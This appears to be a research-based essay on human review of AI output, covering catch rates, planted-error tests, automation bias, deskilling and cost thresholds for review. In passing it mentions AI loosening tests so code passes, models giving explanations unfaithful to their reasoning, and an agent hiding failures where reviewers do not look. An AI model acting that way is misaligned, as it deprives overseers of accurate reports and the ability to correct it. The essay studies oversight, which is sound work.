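Sending the right case to a person achieves little if the person can't judge it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. A lawyer reviewing a contract would not meet all four if they understood it but couldn't stop it, or if they had full authority but were exhausted.

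To judge whether an AI's verdict on a contract is true, and not just plausible, a reviewer needs the contract itself, preferably open at the clause the verdict relies on. If an AI agent has taken many steps, she also needs a record of the files it opened, the searches it ran and the results it discarded, because a polished summary won't show that an earlier step deleted half the data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, concludes that people catch errors only if they can see the right layer of the process.

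A log that ordinary software writes as each step happens is better evidence of what an AI did than the AI's own explanation. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper on policing, cites experiments in which models gave coherent reasons that did not reflect what had produced their answers.

Reviewers also need time. Naito expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, meaning that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. If the department's $15 buys ten minutes, reading 2,000 contracts takes about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time reviewers. If those two reviewers had to approve all 10,000, they would have about two minutes for each.

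Reviewers may do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring helps only for a while if the load keeps compounding. In Naito's model, when the load grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay flat, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. Managers may instead be planning to cut staff. One at a large multinational told researchers quoted in Victoria University of Wellington's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (2026) that he aimed to reduce his engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

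Finally, a reviewer must be able to reject an output. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. Taking away someone's authority may therefore also weaken their sense that the result depends on them. A lawyer has little real authority if she can approve an output with one click, but rejecting it requires a written justification and makes her responsible for a missed deadline.

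### Checking a memo, an analysis and a code change

Naito observes that AI text mixes different kinds of statement, each with its own test. A reported fact should be true, an inference plausible, a calculation correct and an opinion justified. A reviewer can start by sorting the statements by kind.

The most urgent facts to check in a legal memo are its authorities. The reviewer looks up every cited case in a legal database, because a language model predicts plausible text and has no store of verified cases, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains. She then reads the passage the memo relies on and checks that it supports the point and that no later court has overruled the case. A British lawyer commenting on Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) observed that invented cases can take longer to check than real ones because the search never finds them.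 A sensible rule is to send the memo back if a case doesn't turn up after a short search. After comparing the memo's facts with the client's file, the reviewer checks for omissions by running a fresh search for cases that go against the memo's conclusion.

Suppose an AI analyzes a company's data and reports that the company pays its suppliers 41 days after invoice on average. The quickest check is to count the records before and after each step. If 10,000 contracts went in and 8,500 remained after the AI matched them to payments, the missing 1,500 may be contracts the company hasn't paid yet. The reviewer then reruns the analysis from the original data, recalculates the average another way, such as in a spreadsheet, and traces a few contracts by hand. An analysis can pass all these checks and still answer the wrong question. If the contracts set payment deadlines from the delivery date, an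 average counted from the invoice date doesn't show whether the company pays on time.

It helps a reviewer to read the request for a code change before the code, so that the AI's solution doesn't shape her idea of the problem. She runs the tests, confirms that at least one fails without the change, and checks that the AI did not loosen a test to make it pass. Passing tests are limited evidence that code is fit for use. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work in which AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was often still unusable. She should look most closely at lines that delete data, move money or grant access, and at inputs that the tests don't cover.

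### How programmers review AI work

Software development offers the best evidence of how review changes as people get used to AI, because the tools record who approved what. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default, though they could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

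Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

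This suggests that experienced users were still paying some attention, but the study did not measure how many harmful actions they stopped or missed, so it doesn't show whether they supervised well. Someone who approves each action before it runs has less need to interrupt, so part of the increase in interruptions may come from the change in settings. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

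Anthropic moved further from step-by-step approval in August 2026, when it began making an automated check the default on most individual and team subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of requests for single actions, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. This suggests that people think more about a whole plan than about the hundredth request to run a command, although it doesn't prove carelessness, since most single actions were probably safe. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

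*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar change across a whole company. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, slightly more than double. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's use of AI. The cause of the remaining increase is uncertain.

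The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The changes also grew larger, which suggests that developers had not merely split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

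He and colleagues regard the stable reversal rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not conclude that the lost human review had been unnecessary. They note that reversals miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. An undiscovered security hole, for example, leads to no reversal. The company was also a favourable case, because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

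### Does proper checking repeat the work?

The company's reviewers ran short of time. Relins and Birks make a more basic objection, which would apply even to reviewers with plenty of it. They call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that organisations now give to general-purpose AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. The AI automates the reviewer's own analysis, such as summarising a case file, and produces the kind of text the reviewer would otherwise have written.
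2. To find an error in that text, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
3. If she already knows it, the AI's contribution is redundant. If she has to work it out, she repeats the work that the AI was supposed to save.

An organisation can therefore save time only to the extent that it relaxes its oversight. Relins and Birks exempt narrow AI, such as a tool that scores whether two faces match. An officer doesn't redo that calculation, but she knows the tool's error rate and weighs its score against other facts about the case.

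Yuvaraj (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about lawyers in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. He argues that because lawyers have strict duties of honesty and accuracy, greater efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He bases this argument on professional duties and did not measure how long lawyers take.

A formula from the programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, shows how much depends on the cost of checking. It compares the time spent using AI with the time needed to do the job unaided:

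(*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* × *H*)

*W* is the time to write the request, *I* is the wait for an answer, *C* is the time to check it, and *E* is the AI's fee converted into time. *P* is the chance that an answer is good enough to use, and *H* is the time the job takes a person. A result above 1 means that using the AI wastes time. Glyph's example is a 45-minute job with a five-minute request, a one-minute wait, a five-minute check and a negligible fee. If half the answers are usable, the result is 0.49. If one in five is usable, the result is 1.22.

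If premise 2 is right and a proper check takes the full 45 minutes, the result is 1.13 even if every answer is perfect. The formula also leaves out the consequences of errors that the check misses, so it makes the AI look better than it is when checks are hasty.

Premise 2 is false for many tasks. Some problems are much easier to verify than to solve, a property that the AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, illustrates with sudoku. A completed grid takes a minute to check, and the person checking it doesn't need to know how to solve the puzzle. Knowledge work contains both easy and hard checks, often within the same document:

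| Work | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contract verdict | Clause 9 sets a 60-day notice period | Nothing in the contract creates unlimited liability |
| Legal memo | The cited case exists and contains the quotation | The memo omits no important case |
| Data analysis | The total comes out the same on a second run | The total measures what the client needs to know |
| Code change | The tests pass | No input can expose private data |

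Most quick checks are of statements that cite their evidence, because the reviewer only has to look in one place. She has to search everywhere to confirm that a document leaves nothing out. She can make checking easier by returning work that is hard to check, such as any verdict that doesn't cite a clause for each term. *Closing the Loop* (2026) takes this idea further by proposing to translate legal claims into a formal language, so that a program could accept or reject an AI's argument much as a proof checker does in mathematics. Someone would still have to decide what a phrase like "reasonable notice" means in that language.

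Supporters of AI in law also reply that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, as the main article on Slaw points out, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. If premise 2 were true without exception, a senior partner could never save time by delegating. But partners rely partly on knowing the junior, and on warning signs such as hesitant wording or misused terms. Glyph argues that these shortcuts fail with AI, which uses the right expert vocabulary whether or not its answer is correct. Delegation to people shows that checking work can take less time than doing it, but it doesn't show how much less when AI does the work.

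The objection is strongest for work that is both new and hard to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, sorts tasks by these two properties. Routine bug fixes with good tests need almost no human effort, however many there are. Standard reports are also routine, but someone still has to read them. For frontier research and product strategy, people must specify what they want and verify the result, so their effort grows with the amount of work. Automatic checks reduce that effort, but people must still specify what they want.

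The police summaries that worry Relins and Birks are routine to write, but they are also hard to check. To know whether a summary left out the one line that signals danger, an officer has to read the file. The AI may still improve her accuracy, because a second analysis can catch something she overlooked, but it doesn't save her time.

The department's $15 check probably works in the same uneven way. In ten minutes, a lawyer can look up every clause that a verdict cites. She is much less likely to find an indemnity that the AI never mentioned, so omissions may make up a large part of the 20% of errors that even attentive reviewers miss.

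## How often reviewers catch errors

The legal department's calculations assume that an attentive reviewer catches 80% of the AI's errors. The department needs to test its own lawyers to find out their catch rate, because it can't calculate that rate from the number of verdicts they reject.

### Measuring a catch rate

If reviewers never reject a correct verdict, the share they reject equals the AI's error rate multiplied by their catch rate. Very different pairs of numbers give the same product. Suppose the lawyers reject 100 of the month's 10,000 verdicts:

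| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Verdicts rejected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 80% | 100 | 25 |
| 4% | 25% | 100 | 300 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 900 |

A manager who sees only the 100 rejections can't tell these situations apart. If rejections halve over a year, the AI may be making half as many errors, or the lawyers may be catching half as many.

Planting known errors separates the two numbers. The department could do it like this:

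1. Senior lawyers choose contracts for which they have already established the correct verdict.
2. They write a wrong verdict for each one, imitating errors the AI really makes, such as a wrong notice period or a missing indemnity.
3. They slip these verdicts into the ordinary queue, a few a day.
4. They count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer identifies what is wrong.
5. They withdraw the planted verdicts before anyone acts on them, and then tell the reviewer which ones they were.

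The catch rate is the number of planted errors the lawyers catch divided by the number planted. If they catch 80 out of 100, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. With 250 planted errors, the margin shrinks to five points, and reading them costs $3,750. The department should measure the catch rate separately on the 8,000 contracts on which the AI is most confident, because reading those contracts pays only if the lawyers catch more than 60% of the errors there. The department also needs to plant some verdicts that it knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejects every verdict will catch every error.

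A test overstates how well reviewers catch errors if the planted errors are cruder than real ones, or so frequent that they keep reviewers unusually alert. Of those 8,000 verdicts, 100 are wrong, so planting another 100 in a single month would double the error rate. Bainbridge warned that if designers artificially raise the rate of computer failure, operators will stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should reduce that risk.

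Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the results into a performance score. Reviewers would then have a reason to focus on spotting planted errors instead of improving their reviewing more broadly.

Another method needs no planted errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they discover each defect in AI-generated work during review, after review but before release, or after release. The share found during review is a rough catch rate, but it is too high because some defects are never discovered. If the department's lawyers caught 320 errors and only half of the 80 they missed were ever found, their catch rate would appear to be 89% when it was actually 80%.

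AI companies don't seem to have published such tests of their own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the people behind them. It reports that nobody has run or publicly shared a comparable test of those people. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends the same test to executives in general. "A review step that nobody has tested is a signature," Neely writes, and it leaves the signer accountable for the machine's mistakes.

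### Physicians and a failing AI

The best recent measurements come from medicine. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI they have reason to trust begins to fail. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. They had edited the AI's recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

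The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so physicians were right only when they rejected it, which means they caught 58% of the errors. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would have caught 50%.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half had to answer on their own before seeing it, and could then change their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people from relying on the AI, but it did not improve accuracy. In the last block, the physicians who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. That gap is weak evidence that cognitive forcing did harm, because each group had only 24 people and individuals differed widely.

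The cognitive-forcing group's first answers also show how accurate the physicians were without advice, which stayed roughly level through all four blocks. From the second block onwards, physicians with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than physicians without advice, so they were catching some of the AI's errors and adopting others.

After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

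The trial has important limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, without a patient or other clinical information. The AI's performance also collapsed faster and more completely than in most real failures, and the blocks always came in the same order. Since the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, Schlicker and colleagues can't say how much of the final result was due to the pictures and how much to the bad advice. A gradual decline in a busy clinic might be harder to notice, but the trial did not test that.

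In an earlier study, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in written work, which is closer to what a lawyer reviews. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

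Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of only about 25% to 35%. Some of them must have edited the draft without correcting the mistake, so a department that counted edits as evidence of careful review would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although omissions take more effort to check for. They were checking short replies to patients, so this may not hold for a 60-page contract.

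Reviewers had similar problems with older technology. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on 33% to 48% of mammograms.

Catch rates this low can make it cheaper for the department to read only the doubtful contracts. If its lawyers caught only 30% of errors, the total cost would be $710,000 a month for reading all 10,000 contracts, compared with $650,000 for reading only the 2,000 doubtful ones. Below a catch rate of about 19%, reading every contract would cost more than it saved.

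### Whether people and AI do better together

Catching errors is only half of a reviewer's effect, because reviewers also change correct answers to wrong ones. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *r* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Assuming that the reviewer fixes every error she catches, review improves accuracy only if

*e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the contract AI, the left side is 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032. A lawyer who wrongly changed more than about one in 30 correct verdicts would therefore introduce more errors than she removed. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, the limit would be about one in 124. A reviewer whose own accuracy stays the same can therefore start to add more errors than she removes as the AI improves.

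In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often people and AI together outperform either alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

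On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

Results differed greatly between types of task. On decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to confirm that gain, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. By this division, approving a contract is a decision task and drafting a memo is a creative one.

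Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both cases with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, four points below the AI alone. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%.

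Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. Bainbridge described the unfavourable case in 1983, in which engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task" because an operator whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision has no sound basis for choosing between their own answer and the machine's.

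The latest evidence doesn't show that newer AI is easier to work with. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that the losses disappeared when the 2024 analysis was restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a new analysis of 420 papers on generative AI that had almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35).

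AI agents searched for, selected and read the papers for the new analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or extracted wrong figures. The comparison with the human or the AI, whichever did better alone, also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

Neither analysis shows that an organisation should remove its reviewers. An experiment can show afterwards whether the person or the AI performs better alone, but a legal department has to decide before it knows. The measures are also averages, whereas a department may care most about avoiding a few very expensive errors. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, so the losses may result more from that arrangement than from human judgement in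 general.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback, so participants in the others had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Reviewers in a real department may be in the same position if nobody tells them what became of the contracts they approved.

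### Why reviewers miss errors

Several different mechanisms can make a reviewer approve a wrong output, and each calls for a different response.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The reviewer relies on the suggestion instead of searching for evidence. A lawyer who sees an AI tool's finding of "no unlimited liability" may read only the liability clause and miss a schedule at the back of the contract that removes the cap.

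**Anchoring** is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment. A lawyer who has already read the verdict "low risk" may interpret an ambiguous clause more generously than she otherwise would. Unlike automation bias, anchoring depends on the order of events, so she can avoid it by reading the contract before the verdict.

The heart-sound trial helps separate the two. Many physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice gave up correct answers they had already written down. If anchoring had been the main problem, these physicians should have done better. As the AI's advice got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that, after repeated disagreement, the physicians may have doubted themselves before they doubted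 an AI with a reported accuracy of 96%.

**Approval fatigue** is the loss of attention that follows many routine requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who keep clicking "approve" to let the agent continue, and gradually stop looking at what they approve. As explained above, a high approval rate can't prove that users have stopped looking, so a later section describes a test that compared human approvals with an automated checker.

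Attention also fades when too little happens. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching for only about half an hour when very little happens on the source they are monitoring. She noted that requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The department's lawyers face both problems, because they have a great many verdicts to approve and very few of them are wrong.

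**Lost awareness of the situation** means that the reviewer lacks knowledge more than attention. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system lacks that knowledge when an alarm sounds, and has to act on minimal information. Similarly, a lawyer who sees only the AI's verdict on a contract has to reconstruct or guess why the parties added an unusual clause, whereas a lawyer who negotiated the contract would know.

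AI agents make this harder, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because they produce long streams of plans, searches and intermediate results faster than anyone can follow. Programmers who supervise them take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict which parts of its work a reviewer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts. Planted errors would not reveal this gap in review unless somebody planted them in the same parts.

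### Losing the skill to check

The mechanisms above can affect even a fully competent reviewer, and over time the competence itself may fade. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who spends years monitoring an automated process may become an inexperienced one. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely needed. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

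The most widely discussed evidence for such a loss in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the bowel done partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of procedures in which the physicians found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

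*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this effect. It treats the Polish result as an early signal because the researchers did not randomly assign procedures to the periods before and after. Differences between the patients in the two periods, a seasonal effect or some other change at the centres could explain part of the decline.

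A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 procedures before they used the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The team measured the share of procedures in which the physician found a growth of at least five millimetres.

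| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group, and so no sign that the physicians had lost skill or learned from the AI.

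The two studies may not contradict each other. In Norway, the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced physicians there did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The Polish physicians were also still using the AI for some patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Skill loss is possible but not established by this evidence, and neither study covers more than a few years.

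Both studies measured how well physicians find growths without AI, not how well they check an AI's findings. But a physician who finds fewer growths unaided is less likely to notice one that the AI has missed. Similarly, a lawyer who no longer drafts indemnities may not notice when one is missing.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They respond that people only have to evaluate the documents a search engine returns, but authorising an agent's actions requires following a plan as it unfolds. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence is self-reports and early findings, and the Norwegian trial is a reason not to assume that every skill will decay.

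### What helps reviewers

Researchers have tested a few remedies, with mixed results. Cognitive forcing failed in the heart-sound trial, but Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced overreliance on AI. The technique may suit some tasks better than others, and it slows review. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

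Feedback looks more promising. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people and AI together did somewhat better in experiments that told participants the right answers than in those that didn't. The difference was largest when the AI also explained its advice. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), but they did worse when participants got explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). Plausibly, people learn which explanations to believe only by finding out which ones were wrong. But no experiment varied feedback alone, so other differences between the experiments may be responsible. The department could provide feedback with little effort by revealing its planted errors.

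Narrowing the reviewer's job may also help. An organisation can give the AI and the reviewer the parts of the task each does better, instead of asking the reviewer to approve the AI's complete answer. For instance, the AI could extract dates and payment terms while a lawyer alone decides whether the liability clause is acceptable. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a benefit. The 2026 analysis found better joint results where people and AI divided the work, but this too is a comparison between different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled trials.

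Changes to the interface have had less consistent results. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The subject of the explanation may matter. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance on a control task. For the contract AI, that could mean a notice such as "often misses terms in schedules" next to the verdict.

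A checklist might help reviewers catch omissions. AI judges became better at finding missing facts in medical notes when Fox and colleagues had them first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. A lawyer could likewise check each contract against a list of required clauses. The researchers tested the method on AI judges, so we can only guess whether it would help human reviewers.

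Mitchell and colleagues propose many more remedies, drawing on research into automation and attention, but their paper doesn't test them. Applied to the legal department, some of them would look like this:

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Change in the legal department |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Approval fatigue | A lawyer stops checking verdicts after a set time |
| Rotation | Fatigue and lost awareness | Lawyers alternate between checking verdicts and negotiating contracts |
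| Batch review | Too many small requests | One lawyer reviews all the documents in a deal together |
| Questions before approval | Automation bias | For a large contract, the lawyer writes down which assumption her approval rests on |
| Separate roles | A motive to approve | The manager waiting for a contract can't be the one who approves it |
| Practice without AI | Skill loss | Each lawyer regularly reviews some contracts unaided |

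Breaks, rotation and separate roles don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing that she is tired. Bainbridge suggested that automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. A fluent verdict on a contract could similarly hide the fact that the type of contract is new to the AI, and returning no verdict would be safer.

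Practice without AI also goes back to Bainbridge, who proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. The Norwegian trial doesn't test periodic practice, since its physicians stopped using the AI altogether. The department would lose some speed on the contracts its lawyers reviewed unaided, but it would gain a record of their own verdicts, which it needs for learning to defer and for finding out whether they are still better than the AI at any part of the work.

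## Setting thresholds and correcting a system in use

To stop a mistake from recurring, someone has to change the AI system or the rules around it. The legal department can adjust five things, and the same people shouldn't decide all of them.

| What people adjust | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Review threshold | Send a verdict to a lawyer if its chance of error is above 1% | Managers set the costs and analysts calculate the threshold |
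| Weight given to each kind of error | Treat accepting a bad contract as 25 times worse than rejecting a good one | The people who answer for the losses |
| Training settings | The learning rate | Engineers, or a search program |
| Prompts and instructions | "Flag any liability cap below the contract's value" | Lawyers write the policy and engineers test the wording |
| Data sources | Let the AI read side agreements as well as the main contract | Lawyers and engineers, with whoever controls the files |

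Engineers can set the learning rate on their own, but the weight given to each kind of error is a value judgment, because data cannot determine how many delayed deals are as bad as one bad contract. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends that business and risk managers help define these weights. They should do this before anyone sees the test results, since otherwise they may accept whatever the system achieved. The same mistake can also matter more in one process than another. A wrong date is a nuisance in a search index but can be a legal failure when it sets a filing deadline.

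Prompts mix the two kinds of decision. Even a harmless-looking instruction such as "Flag unusual indemnities" leaves the AI to decide what the company regards as unusual.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a verdict is wrong, *r* the reviewer's catch rate, *L* the cost of an uncaught error and *c* the cost of a check. Letting the verdict through costs *p* × *L* on average. Checking it costs *c*, plus the cost of the errors that the reviewer misses. A check therefore pays when

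*c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

For the contract AI, the threshold is 15 / (0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.94%. A lawyer should read every verdict with a greater chance of being wrong. If the confidence scores are accurate, those are the verdicts with a confidence below about 99.1%.

Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for financial documents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces a simpler version to work published in 1977. In that version, review prevents the whole loss, so a 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the possible loss, but not one that costs 40%.

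The threshold moves with the catch rate and the cost of an error:

| Catch rate | Cost of an uncaught error | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2,000 | 0.94% |
| 50% | $2,000 | 1.5% |
| 30% | $2,000 | 2.5% |
| 80% | $200 | 9.4% |
| 80% | $50,000 | 0.04% |

When the catch rate falls to 50%, the department should send fewer contracts to its lawyers, because each check prevents less damage. A manager who discovers poor reviewing needs to raise the catch rate before ordering more reviews.

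The threshold can also cost less than both of the department's earlier options, reading everything and reading only the doubtful fifth. Suppose the confidence scores can split the other 8,000 contracts into 4,000 with 90 errors and 4,000 with ten. The chance of error in the safer half is 0.25%. Reading that half costs $60,000 and catches eight of the ten errors, which would have cost $16,000 if missed. If the lawyers skip it, the monthly total falls from $310,000 to $266,000.

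The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct verdict to a wrong one. If they do this to 0.5% of the correct verdicts they check, and each mistake costs $2,000, then these mistakes cost an average of $10 per correct verdict checked. The threshold then rises from 0.94% to about 1.55%.

It also treats all errors alike. Suppose that 150 of the AI's 400 errors are bad contracts that it accepts, at $5,000 each, and 250 are good contracts that it rejects, at $200 each. The average error still costs $2,000, but a lawyer should read an "acceptable" verdict if its chance of error is above 0.38%, and an "unacceptable" verdict only if it is above 9.4%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with a wider gap, using a system that predicts whether the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. The paper assumes that a missed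 warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, the system should ask for review above a 1% chance of error when it predicts a safe day, but above 33% when it predicts a warm one.

Unequal costs also change which verdict the AI should give. If a contract has a chance *q* of being bad, accepting it costs *q* × $5,000 on average and rejecting it costs (1 − *q*) × $200. Without a reviewer, the AI should reject the contract once *q* passes 200 / (200 + 5,000), or about 3.8%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also uses this standard formula. At that threshold, the AI will reject many contracts that are probably fine, which will lower its ordinary accuracy score.

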